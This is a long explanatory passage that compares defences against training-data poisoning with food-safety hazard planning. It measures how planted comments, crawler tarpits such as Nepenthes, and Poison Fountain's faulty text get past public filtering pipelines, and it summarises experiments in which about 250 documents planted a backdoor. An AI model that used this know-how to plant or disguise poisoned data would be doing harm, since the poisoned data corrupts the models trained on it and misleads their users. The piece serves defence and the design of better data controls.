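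Two later steps in Dolma 3 could favour planted text. When the pipeline finds a group of near-identical pages, it keeps the most recently crawled copy. If Common Crawl saved an article before and after someone added a short comment, the surviving copy would be the one with the comment. The developers also repeat the highest-quality pages up to seven times in training. A comment on one of those pages could be repeated along with it, and seven repeats would cancel 0.85 of the 1.4 logs. Both effects follow from the published rules, but HALFLIFE didn't measure either, and how often they occur is unknown.

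Another step works in the opposite direction. Dolma 3 searches for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (around 80 English words) and removes the extra copies. HALFLIFE reports only the removal of whole duplicate documents, so it may overestimate the survival of a long comment that someone pasted on many sites. This step would miss shorter comments and copies with different wording.

### Adverts and rewritten pages

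Website owners also let strangers add text by renting space to advertising networks that choose the adverts automatically. HALFLIFE found that this poses almost no hazard to text datasets, even though anyone with money can place an advert on thousands of respectable sites.

Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, without running the programs it contains. Automatically sold adverts load only when those programs run. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

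They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs the programs, as a normal browser would. Most slots filled, but usually with a sealed frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot access. Only 5.6% contained readable text, and the researchers found none written by an advertiser. About two-thirds of the readable text was Google's own suggested topics, and the rest was stray computer code.

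A HACCP team could reasonably leave these adverts off its list of significant hazards. The analysis doesn't cover sponsored articles or adverts that a publisher places itself, which can look like ordinary page text. Advertising networks seal their frames for reasons other than protecting training data, so a developer who relied on the sealing would need to recheck it whenever the crawler or the advertising technology changed.

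Rewriting is closer to pasteurisation because it alters the text but keeps the page. Some developers already have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose, hoping to improve their training data. To test how this affects poison, the researchers inserted four kinds into pages that had passed the quality filters, split the text into paragraphs, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. The log reductions below are again converted from the study's percentages.

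| Planted material | Still present after rewriting | Log reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| A trigger followed by an unsafe answer (survival of the trigger) | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% | 0.2 |

The results make sense because a paraphrase should keep the meaning of a passage but may change everything else. An odd trigger phrase usually disappears because it adds nothing to the meaning, while a good paraphrase preserves a false claim because the claim is what the passage means. In the third row, the unsafe content itself survived in 70% of documents, so losing the trigger would break the backdoor but leave most of the unsafe text in the dataset.

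The juice rule judges a treatment by its effect on the most resistant organism. By that standard, rewriting should be rated at 0.2 logs, regardless of its effect on random characters. An attacker can choose which kind of poison to plant. The favourable claims that survived best also shifted the preferences of small models in HALFLIFE's training runs, although later instruction training removed most of the effect.

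The rewriting method proposed in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) may do better. It gives the rewriting model harmless examples to draw on. The paper includes a proof that this makes a harmless result more likely than rewriting without examples, and reports that the method defends against both backdoors and poison without a trigger. However, it covers fine-tuning, a stage of post-training, not pretraining. A rewriter also can't learn from harmless examples which of two car makers is better. To remove false claims, it would have to identify them, and the more freely it changed the claims on a page, the more true ones it might spoil.

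### Leaving the comments out

HALFLIFE suggests three controls for developers. The most direct is comment-aware extraction, in which the extraction program would either drop visitors' comments before saving the text or send them through separate, stricter filters.

Existing tools can drop comment sections from web pages. Dolma 3 uses an extractor called Resiliparse, and the documentation for its *HTML2Text* lists a setting that determines whether comment sections count as main content. Trafilatura, another common extractor, has a similar option. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, used Trafilatura with comments switched off.

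Extraction is the strongest candidate for a critical control point among the steps in HALFLIFE's formula, because it can target the hazard specifically. An extractor that recognises a comment section can remove it and leave the article, which a quality score can't do. If extraction removed 99% of comments, its log reduction would rise from 0.14 to 2, and the developer would keep almost all the articles.

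Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well the switch works. Extractors recognise comment sections by simple rules, and websites build those sections in many ways, so some comments will get through. HALFLIFE's method could test this by inserting comments into saved pages, running the extractor with comments turned off, and counting how many remain. The same test should record how much article text the extractor removes by mistake.

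Comments also have some value because they correct errors in articles and explain how a recipe or code worked in practice. Visitors write nearly everything on a discussion forum, so removing their contributions would leave little of the page. Forums would need a different control, or the developer would have to knowingly accept the hazard there.

HALFLIFE next proposes provenance-aware filtering, which would flag pages with open comment forms or give them less weight in training. If its 3.4% estimate is right, a developer could drop every page the study counts as open to planted comments and still keep 96.6% of the crawl. The existing filters discard far more text and provide much less protection.

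The protection would be incomplete. A website may have closed its comment form after someone posted, and a site that requires an account may give one to anyone with an email address. Pages with open forms could also be more useful than average if many are blogs where people describe things they have tried. A developer could test this by training small models with and without those pages.

The last proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat new comments as suspect. This resembles the delay before releasing a Wikipedia snapshot, except that most websites don't have many editors checking recent changes. A comment may still be there six months later because a careful moderator approved it or because the owner abandoned the site.

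Many pages have no earlier snapshot. According to Vaughan and Nagel, 783 million of the 2.16 billion pages in the December 2025 crawl (36%) were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. Even an address it has visited before may be missing from the previous month's crawl, since Common Crawl engineers describe successive crawls as partial samples of a changing web. In Common Crawl's published statistics, the overlap in identical content from one month to the next is about as small as the 1% error in the estimate. A rule that rejected every altered page would leave almost nothing, so the comparison has to distinguish a new comment from a new advert or a changed date. That requires recognising comments, as comment-aware extraction does.

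Developers would also have to keep records that deduplication usually destroys, as *RefinedGAW* did. It reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts and kept a summary of the addresses and capture times for each text, with links to differing versions from the same address. With those records, someone who discovers a planted comment can look up when it first appeared and which version of the page came before it.

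Website owners could reduce the hazard at its source by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly anyone can post, and moderating comments. About 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so a safer default setting in WordPress could affect more of them than thousands of owners acting separately. A dairy can push a farm to improve its hygiene by refusing its milk, but leaving a blog out of a dataset puts no such pressure on the blogger, who loses nothing and may prefer to be excluded.

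## Poison Fountain and Nepenthes: planted text that reached public datasets

Unlike bloggers whose comment boxes let strangers plant text, some website owners plant it themselves, using tools that feed crawlers pages of errors or nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the study that ran poisoned and clean text through public pipelines, also tracked the output of three such tools. Crawlers collected some of these pages from the live web, whereas HALFLIFE only simulated its comments.

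### What the operators want

Many of the people who run these tools are angry about the burden crawlers put on their servers. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, measured the load on git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system. Fourteen processor cores did nothing but turn code changes into web pages for scrapers, which took more computing than all legitimate use of the site. The scrapers could have copied the entire history with a standard download command, as the site invites everyone to do.

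Similar stories prompted a programmer who goes by Aaron B to release Nepenthes in January 2025, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. In one, Anthropic's crawler had visited the repair website iFixit more than a million times in a day. Nepenthes is a tarpit, a maze of generated pages that load slowly on purpose and link only to more such pages. Site owners can also fill the pages with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word from those that followed the previous few in some sample text, so the phrases sound normal but the page as a whole is meaningless.

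Aaron B's website describes using the program defensively, to bury a site's real pages under so many false addresses that a crawler is unlikely to find them, or offensively, to waste AI companies' computing power and fill their disks with rubbish. Aaron B labelled the program as deliberately malicious, and told 404 Media that boycotts and voting were no longer enough to change how the internet was going. heise online's *Nepenthes* points out that the maze also puts a load on the owner's own server and traps search engines' crawlers, so the site will probably disappear from Google's results.

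A similar program, Iocaine, has a milder stated purpose. Its documentation, *iocaine 2.4.0*, calls it a defence that reduces the load from crawlers without burdening human visitors.

Poison Fountain, launched around the start of 2026, targets the models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website, where its organizers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous member told *The Register* that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. The member argued that regulation can't stop the technology because it has already spread worldwide.

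Participating websites pass crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain's server, which generates new text or code each time. The output looks like technical documentation or a working program but contains mistakes. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions, each of which reached every participating site without the site owners doing anything.

Some supporters try to spare crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file where a site lists pages crawlers should not visit. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, hides links to poisoned pages but lists those pages in robots.txt by default, so only crawlers that ignore the file should collect them. Poison Fountain's own server returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt, and the public Nepenthes maze is also open to crawlers, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt can still collect pages from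 both.

Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) places the practice in a tradition of protest and workplace sabotage, and gives the example of hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. A hazard plan has to address planted text whether or not the people who planted it had a just cause. Their intent does affect the label, so Poison Fountain's output is data poisoning, while a maze whose owner only wants to keep crawlers away is closer to contamination.

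### 564 documents in Common Crawl

The researchers collected 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit discussions of these tools. Eight were public addresses that someone had said were serving generated content. The researchers searched Common Crawl's index for each of the eight, downloaded every archived page and checked its contents. The counts below cover the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

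| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain server | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made maze | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

With six crawls of about two billion pages each, this is roughly one page in 20 million. It is also weak evidence that the tools have caught on, because their own developers run all three addresses. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers and one returned only "too many requests" errors. A third built its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved an empty page. A fourth served ordinary blog posts. The fifth was an independent copy of Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

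However, 564 is a minimum. The researchers also checked two sites run by Iocaine's developer and found another 4,353 distinct documents in Common Crawl. They left these out of the total because nobody in their Reddit data had mentioned the sites. Including them would make the count almost nine times as high, so the result depends heavily on which sites the researchers know to check.

People disagree about whether a maze can trap a modern crawler. heise online cites a commenter who argued that large crawlers limit how many pages they take from one site. Aaron B replied that the server's logs recorded millions of visits. The researchers tested the principle with their own crawler. On an ordinary website, it ran out of pages after 395 requests. In an Iocaine maze with pages of similar size, it reached the researchers' cap of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still waiting. Such a crawl ends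 only when the crawler reaches its own limit. Common Crawl took 511 pages from the Nepenthes maze in six months, which suggests that its limits work, though they still let in some nonsense.

A hazard plan for mazes could sensibly limit the number of pages crawled per site. This limit would do less against Poison Fountain, which can reach a crawler through a few pages on each of many sites.

### Faulty code that passes

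The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three members of the team checked a sample of 322 for four kinds of defect: broken logic, false statements of fact, calls to software functions that don't exist, and misuse of functions that do. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. When one program had a value to save, it saved a blank instead. A sports report described a game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

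The three readers agreed closely on which documents were defective. But they read only Poison Fountain's output, and ordinary code has bugs too, so the audit can't show how far 66.5% is above the normal rate.

The researchers then put the code through the filters used for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code. These filters remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files with few letters or digits. They passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, a log reduction of 0.03, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Among the audited documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

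These filters test whether a file looks like code, as Poison Fountain's files do, but none of them runs the program or checks what it does. Watered-down milk containing melamine similarly appeared rich in protein because the test measured only nitrogen.

StarCoder2's training data came from public code repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads the code to a repository. A tool called Slopinator already does this, but the researchers didn't trace its output.

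They recommend that developers check whether the functions a program calls exist. By their own figures, this probably wouldn't help much. Only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code called outside software that the check couldn't find, compared with 10.0% of the real code in The Stack, a standard collection. A developer who rejected every such file would discard a larger share of the real code than of the poisoned code.

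A more obvious check is to have a language model read each file. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human readers. Three flagged close to the right share of documents as defective, but largely the wrong ones. The models were weakest at spotting broken logic and misused functions, which require reading the whole document. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger one might do better. But a score that is accurate only on average is useless as a critical limit, because the developer has to decide which files to discard.

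### Why one filter keeps half the text and another almost none

How much of Poison Fountain's text survived varied enormously by pipeline. The researchers rebuilt the public pipelines for C4, FineWeb and DCLM, which all start from Common Crawl. C4 is an older Google dataset, FineWeb comes from the company Hugging Face, and DCLM is the language-model counterpart of the DataComp image project.

| Text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
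|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 2.0% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

DCLM and FineWeb reject almost all genuine technical documentation (last row), and C4 keeps about half of it, just as it does with Poison Fountain's text. This suggests that the difference between DCLM and C4 in the first row doesn't reflect how well they catch poison.

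One rule caused 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text. It comes from DeepMind's filters for Gopher, which C4 doesn't use, and requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, so it often fails this test whether or not it is accurate. Poison Fountain's developer could avoid the main obstacle by switching from software manuals to plain prose.

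Poison Fountain's text also seems to do better than ordinary web pages under FineWeb and C4, mostly because so many ordinary pages fail the English test. Of the ordinary pages that pass it, 33.2% survive FineWeb and 46.8% survive C4. By that fairer comparison, FineWeb holds back a good part of Poison Fountain's text, though for the wrong reason, and C4 holds back none.

Statistical quality filters did no better than the simple rules. DCLM's classifier alone would have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages, so DCLM's very low survival rate must come mainly from its other steps. FineWeb's educational-value classifier also gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's own pages.

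The home-made maze provides the clearest evidence that the filters select pages by form rather than meaning. Its archived pages were nonsense, yet 69.1% of them passed FineWeb's filters, compared with 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages. The researchers rebuilt the blogger's page layout, filled it with scrambled sentences from Darwin's *The Descent of Man* and changed one feature of the layout at a time. With normal punctuation, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters, but without punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% did. C4 rejected about half of the pages in either layout because the book's discussion of sexual selection contains terms on its list of forbidden words.

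These are all public pipelines. The companies that train the largest models don't publish their filters, and the researchers tested none of those filters. A company could be checking facts or running code before training, or relying on much the same rules as FineWeb.

### One page traced into FineWeb

The researchers searched FineWeb, a training dataset, for the tools' pages. FineWeb keeps enough information about each document to match it with the original crawl.

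The version of FineWeb they searched uses crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Of the three captured sources, only the Nepenthes maze had pages in those crawls. Common Crawl had saved 53 of the maze's pages across four crawls in 2025. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those four crawls, which could have included 36 of the 53 pages.

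At least one maze page reached FineWeb. Its text includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter rated it 98.5% likely to be English. The capture time recorded in FineWeb matches Common Crawl's record of the maze page to the second, so both records describe the same download, and the page in the dataset can't be a copy that someone posted elsewhere.

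One page is about what the filter tests predict. The page came from a crawl with 34 captures of the maze, and 3.0% of archived maze pages survive the rebuilt FineWeb pipeline, so the expected number of surviving pages is 1.02.

The agreement is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the 3.0% figure. If each page had a 3.0% chance of surviving, the search would still have found nothing about a third of the time. Finding one page out of 36 is also consistent with any survival rate from about 0.1% to 15%. The search is stronger evidence that text from a maze on someone's website can pass through a public archive and a full set of filters into a dataset that people use to train models. If Hugging Face ran the same filters on the 495 Nepenthes documents from early 2026, about 15 would probably get through.

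In food safety terms, this was a successful trace-back. The researchers could follow one bad page to its source and collection time because the records had survived filtering and mixing. Hugging Face could now delete that page from FineWeb, but not from any model already trained on it.

One page of nonsense among hundreds of millions seems very unlikely to change a model. The researchers didn't train a model on any of the tools' output, so Poison Fountain's claim that it damages models remains untested. The experiments in which about 250 documents planted a backdoor don't show whether the claim is true, because those documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ from one document to the next, and a model may learn little from thousands of unrelated mistakes.

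### Text that never repeats

The usual way to trace a known bad file is to search for its hash. This works on the blogger's maze, which reuses a small set of pages under many addresses, so deduplication alone cuts 179 captures to 55 documents. It fails on Poison Fountain because the server generates new text for every request, so the hash of one poisoned page almost never matches that of a page served later.

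The researchers also tried searching for smaller pieces, such as an invented function name or a made-up fact. Every error they had confirmed by hand appeared exactly once in their 2,000 documents, so a search for one would find only the page it came from. The phrases that did recur were harmless ones Poison Fountain had taken from real sources, such as software licences and genuine function names, so finding them in a dataset doesn't prove that it contains poisoned text. The researchers built a program to pick out invented names by comparing them with a list of known ones, but it wrongly flagged 61.5% of real names.

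Crawl records show where a page came from and when, regardless of what it contained, so they provide an unusually good control for addresses that people have disclosed. FineWeb's pipeline already begins by rejecting pages from a list of unwanted addresses, and a developer could add Poison Fountain's server and the known mazes to that list. The critical limit would be zero pages from a listed address, and a computer can check every page against it without judging the text.

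The list would need constant updating and could include only reported addresses. Poison Fountain asks website owners to pass crawlers' requests to its server and return the answers as their own pages. The list would also miss these pages, because their crawl records show the site's address and nothing that points to Poison Fountain.

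## Raw produce and melamine milk: where hazard plans fell short in food

Text pipelines have no step that destroys planted material and keeps the rest, and some of the people who plant it are trying to get it into models. Food safety has also faced both problems. Producers cannot pasteurise raw lettuce, and in 2008 people at Chinese milk-collecting stations deliberately used melamine to cheat a protein test. Specialists used different tools for the two problems, and both are useful to developers of training data.

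### Washing lettuce

Factories wash bagged salad, and customers eat it raw. A typical washing line reduces bacteria by one to three logs, according to the food scientist Eric Wilhelmsen in Food Safety Magazine's *Leafy Green Processing for Ready-to-Eat Salads* (2013). Any process that achieves five logs also damages the leaves, so a five-log requirement would rule out bagged salad. Some treatments kill far more bacteria in the laboratory, but those results haven't carried over to commercial lines. The chlorine in the wash water mainly keeps the water clean, so that bacteria from one dirty batch don't spread to later ones.

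Testing often misses contamination that could make people ill. The usual test combines 60 pieces of leaf into a 150-gram sample. Wilhelmsen estimates that about 1,000 disease-causing bacteria spread through a 1,000-pound lot would probably make at least one person ill. That is an average of one bacterium per 454 grams, so even a perfect laboratory would pass the lot about seven times in ten, and more often if the bacteria were in clumps.

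Filtering training text is less selective than washing lettuce. The wash removes at least 90% of the bacteria and leaves the lettuce, whereas the Dolma 3 filters remove ordinary comments almost as readily as planted ones.

### Sperber's objection and the alternatives

William Sperber, whom Pillsbury hired in 1972 to carry out the first hazard analyses of its consumer foods, argued in *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table* (2005) that the method's success in factories had created false expectations. HACCP worked in factories because they had definite critical control points (CCPs), such as pasteurisation. Most other steps between farm and table have nothing that can eliminate or control the hazard so definitely. Safety measures at those steps are still worthwhile, but most are prerequisite programmes, and Sperber wanted people to call them that.

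This is partly a dispute over terms, but the label matters. If a farm calls its fence a CCP, a record showing that the fence was intact looks like evidence that the lettuce is safe. A developer who called a quality filter a CCP would create the same false impression of safety, and the records would look better than the farm's.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Sperber's paper. Other food scientists, some writing earlier, took different positions on the same problem.

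Dean Cliver, a professor of food safety, wanted to keep the strict definition of a CCP and find treatments that met it. In *HACCP Is Dead*, an opinion piece for the Institute of Food Technologists, he blamed the decline of HACCP partly on regulators who let a CCP merely reduce a hazard to an "acceptable" level. For raw minced beef and poultry, he recommended irradiation, which he said consumer campaigns had kept out of supermarkets. The space programme had excluded foods without an adequate CCP. A developer who followed that rule would exclude every text source without an effective control, which at present means most of the web.

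Frank Bryan, a former US public-health scientist, accepted that some plans only reduce hazards. In Food Safety Magazine's *Current Controversies in the Application of HACCP Systems, Part 2* (2002), he proposed that every plan include a short summary of the hazards that remain, and that this become a separate HACCP principle. Dataset maintainers could do the same now by stating in their documentation, for example, that the filters don't check facts and that visitors' comments are still in the text. The warning would be less useful for data than for meat, though, because a customer who knows that chicken may carry *Salmonella* can make it safe by cooking it.

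European officials and businesses were more hopeful about HACCP on farms. For *One HACCP, Two Approaches*, Hyde, Hoflund and Pautz interviewed 32 food-safety professionals between 2010 and 2012, 14 in the EU and 18 in the US. European law already required HACCP-based plans from all food businesses except primary producers such as farms. Many of the European interviewees expected farms to manage HACCP eventually, partly because so much produce grows in greenhouses and polytunnels. The Americans were more sceptical. The sample was small and some interviewees were suggested by others, so the study is better evidence of what they disagreed about than of how common each view was.

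A developer can do the equivalent of growing produce in a greenhouse by paying known writers for text and accepting none from strangers. But this produces far less text than crawling the open web, which, like an open field, is still exposed to contamination.

### Hygiene and several partial barriers

Food Safety Magazine explains that a treatment strong enough to kill most pathogens would make fresh produce unsaleable. So people from industry, government and universities developed Good Agricultural Practices, which aim to keep bacteria off the crop while it is on the farm. The topics covered include irrigation water, manure, workers' hygiene and wild animals in the field.

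American law then moved in the same direction with the Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in 2011, and its main rule for food factories, which followed in 2015. The rule requires preventive controls, a broader category than CCPs. These can include a heating step with a critical limit, but also cleaning, supplier checks and a recall plan. Not all of them need a critical limit. FDA's *Final Rule on Preventative Controls for Human Food* (2015) exempts farms, which come under a separate rule for produce.

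McEntire, in *Beyond HACCP and Preventive Controls*, considers this approach a better fit for fruit and vegetables, because a company without a true CCP can still combine several measures that each reduce the risk. But McEntire, who ran food safety at a produce trade association, also found that many companies treated the hazard analysis as a formality. Their forms asked whether a step needed a preventive control, yes or no, and the reasons given were often just a stock phrase. The produce rule has the opposite weakness, because the FDA has already chosen the controls and growers aren't required to think through their own risks.

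For training data, the broader category includes the partial measures that researchers have proposed: leaving out comments, limiting the pages taken from one site, blocking known addresses, and waiting before accepting a Wikipedia snapshot. Several weak barriers can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail independently. Three barriers that each stop 90% of the planted pages would together achieve three logs if a page's chance of passing one didn't depend on whether it passed the others. If the same 10% of pages pass all three, the total is still one log, and an attacker would look for pages of that kind.

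### How watered-down milk passed a protein test

In China in 2008, some milk was watered down before it reached dairies. Adding water lowers the protein content, which dairies tested, but the common tests measure nitrogen and infer the protein from it. This inference is reliable for unadulterated milk, since nearly all the nitrogen in milk is in its protein.

Melamine is an industrial chemical used in plastics. IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) gives its nitrogen content as 67% by mass. Milk protein is about 16% nitrogen, so a test that estimates protein from nitrogen counts a gram of melamine as roughly four grams of protein. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports that people at milk-collecting stations added melamine to diluted raw milk. The milk passed the test, and manufacturers made infant formula from it.

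By the end of November 2008, doctors had diagnosed urinary stones in 294,000 infants and young children. More than 50,000 had gone to hospital, and the authorities had confirmed six deaths. Chen's *What Can We Learn from the 2008 Melamine Crisis in China?* gives these figures from the Chinese health ministry. Most of the children had no symptoms, but some suffered acute kidney failure.

An ordinary HACCP plan for milk would have offered little protection against melamine, because pasteurisation kills bacteria but doesn't affect melamine. Hazard teams also list the hazards that experience suggests are reasonably likely, and few teams would have thought to list a plastics ingredient. But there had been a warning the year before, when pet food containing melamine, exported from China to North America, killed hundreds of cats and dogs, according to Scientific American's *Again with the melamine?*

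Text filters rely on a similar shortcut. They check for full sentences and ordinary punctuation, which usually accompany useful content when people write to inform, just as nitrogen accompanies protein in unadulterated milk. Poison Fountain's faulty text has these features but lacks the useful content.

A dairy could respond by testing for melamine or by measuring protein more directly. A melamine test would miss the next nitrogen-rich powder, just as blocking the addresses of known poison servers would miss new ones. It is better to measure what the buyer cares about, which for text means running the code or checking the claims. That is much harder to do for billions of pages than measuring protein is for a tank of milk.

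### Separate plans for attackers

Food companies now use separate methods for deliberate harm. BSI, the British standards body, says companies had not routinely used HACCP against malicious contamination, fraud or extortion. Smart Food Safe's *Knowing your HACCP from your TACCP and VACCP* (2024) distinguishes the two methods used in Britain by motive. Threat Assessment Critical Control Point (TACCP) covers malicious contamination, while Vulnerability Assessment Critical Control Point (VACCP) covers fraud for profit. VACCP became prominent after 2013, when horsemeat turned up in products sold as beef. Melamine milk belongs under VACCP because the people who added the melamine wanted to sell watered-down milk and had no evident wish to hurt children.

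For TACCP, the company adds staff from personnel and site security to its HACCP team. The team considers who might want to attack the company and how, looking at employees, contractors, cleaners and visitors as well as ingredients. The latest British guide, BSI's *PAS 96:2026* (2026), says that identifying every possible attack isn't practical and directs effort to where it is most needed. These assessments aren't compulsory for every British food company, but *The importance of TACCP* (Leathers, 2023) notes that a major certification scheme and the large retailers now require them.

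The US legally requires larger food companies to plan for attacks. According to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*, the requirement covers 3,400 firms with 9,800 facilities. The rule addresses acts intended to cause wide-scale harm, such as terrorism, while the preventive-controls rules cover fraud.

A covered company starts with a vulnerability assessment, in which it examines every step of production. The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Food Defense Measures*, sets out three things to evaluate at each one:

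- how severe and widespread the harm to public health could be if someone added a contaminant there
- how much physical access a person has to the food
- how able an attacker would be to contaminate it successfully

The company must also consider an attacker who works there. Each step with a significant vulnerability is an "actionable process step" and needs a mitigation strategy, such as a lock on a tank or a second person in the room. The company records why it did or didn't select each step, monitors whether staff carry out the strategies, and reviews the plan at least every three years, or sooner if it learns of a new vulnerability.

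The company can do all of this without knowing what the poison is. When the FDA worked through more than 50 such assessments with industry and other agencies, it assumed an unnamed contaminant that was highly lethal and could survive heat. Four kinds of activity were consistently the most vulnerable: loading bulk liquids, storing liquids, handling minor ingredients, and mixing. A little poison added during any of them would spread through a lot of food.

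The agency's worked example is a peanut butter factory with 18 steps. The three actionable steps are storing opened ingredients, grinding and mixing. Roasting, an obvious candidate for a CCP against *Salmonella*, isn't actionable because nobody can get into the roaster and it does no mixing. A company that defended only its CCPs against attack would therefore protect the wrong steps.

A data pipeline has similar weak points. A small, valued dataset that a developer repeats several times resembles a minor ingredient, since a change to a few files reaches the model many times. The question about inside attackers is also useful, because most research on poisoned web text concerns outsiders. An employee or contractor who could alter files after the last filter would bypass all the filters. To detect such changes, the developer could record a cryptographic hash of each file straight after filtering,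 store the list where the same person couldn't change it, and check the files against it just before training.

### An editable encyclopedia under the US rule

Nobody appears to have applied the US rule to training data. The example below applies it to Wikipedia, because researchers have measured how often bad edits could get into its snapshots.

The first factor is the scale of harm. For food, the FDA considers the number of servings, how quickly the product reaches people, and how much of the contaminant is dangerous. For Wikipedia, the counterparts are the number of datasets that include it, how many times developers repeat it in training, and how many people use the resulting models, all of which can be large. The counterpart of a dangerous dose is the number of altered articles it takes to change a model, which is much less certain. A cautious assessor would rate the potential harm as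 high until experiments showed otherwise.

Access is easier to judge. A food assessor looks for gates, lids and seals, and most Wikipedia articles have no equivalent because the project depends on letting strangers edit. The site protects some articles and blocks some users, but any assessor would still have to rate access as very high. The rule's distinction between insiders and outsiders also fails here, because a stranger can become a trusted editor.

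Attackers are less able to contaminate the data than their access suggests. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of well-timed edits would reach the English snapshot, so an attacker would need about 15 attempts for each success. That low success rate is less reassuring than it would be in a food factory, where one failed attempt could mean prison, because a failed attempt on a website usually leads to a reversed edit and perhaps a blocked account.

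Two high ratings and a moderate one would probably make this source a significant vulnerability. The developer can't control the editing, so the actionable step is accepting the snapshot. One mitigation strategy would be to wait a day and apply any reversals made in the meantime. A supervisor could check the logs to confirm that this was done every time, without knowing what a poisoned article looks like.

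The hard part is explaining in writing why the strategy is good enough. The rule requires it to "significantly" minimise the vulnerability but gives no number. A day's delay would let editors catch more bad edits but would do nothing about the ones they never notice, and two developers could honestly disagree about whether that is significant.

The three questions are more useful for comparing sources. Altering a fixed archive of court judgments might do as much harm as altering Wikipedia, but very few people can do it. An abandoned wiki that anyone can edit might have nobody left to reverse a bad edit, but it might also contribute so little text that a developer could drop it without noticing the difference. A developer could rank sources this way today and spend most on protecting those at the top. The ranking can't provide a critical limit, because it doesn't measure how much poison remains.

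### Suppliers that nobody can inspect

Food companies can also choose their suppliers. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule for Preventive Controls for Human Food Fact Sheet* (2024) says that when a supplier has to control a hazard, the factory may accept the ingredient only from approved suppliers, or temporarily from an unapproved one if it verifies the material before use. Government inspectors can visit suppliers, and courts can punish them.

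A crawler collects data from millions of websites whose owners the developer doesn't know. Reviewing a million sites for ten minutes each would take one person more than 80 working years, and some of the sites would change hands before the review was finished. The temporary exception doesn't help either, because it requires verifying the material on arrival, which the text filters that researchers have tested can't do. The developer also can't put pressure on the website owners, because it doesn't buy anything from them.

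Supplier approval carries over to data that developers buy or commission, including licensed archives and much of the material for post-training. A contract for this data can require records of who wrote each item, allow inspections, and let the developer reject a delivery. Post-training sets are small but can strongly affect how a model behaves, so approving their suppliers may matter more than their share of the total text suggests.

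Being able to name suppliers wouldn't be enough on its own. Sanlu, the first company found to have sold contaminated formula, could name suppliers, and it blamed one of them for the melamine. Gossner and colleagues place the tampering at the collecting stations between the farms and the factory. A data vendor may likewise buy from subcontractors or fill part of an order with text from the open web, so a developer who approves only the vendor hasn't necessarily approved the people who wrote the text.

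## The 250-document experiments and the search for a safe limit

A developer who can't inspect every supplier or filter out every planted page has to expect some poison in the training data. A hazard plan could limit how much to accept, but only if someone can find an amount that reliably does no harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor.

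### The same dose at every size

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers chose a simple, easily measured backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears.

Larger models also trained on more clean text. The standard amount was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model's training set was more than 20 times the size of the smallest model's. Still, 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor at every model size with about the same effect, which suggests that the extra clean text did not dilute the poison. A set of 100 documents never worked.

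Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A percentage is therefore a poor critical limit. The last column below shows how many poisoned documents a limit of 0.001% of training tokens would allow. That column is not in the study, but is calculated from the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

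| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 71 |
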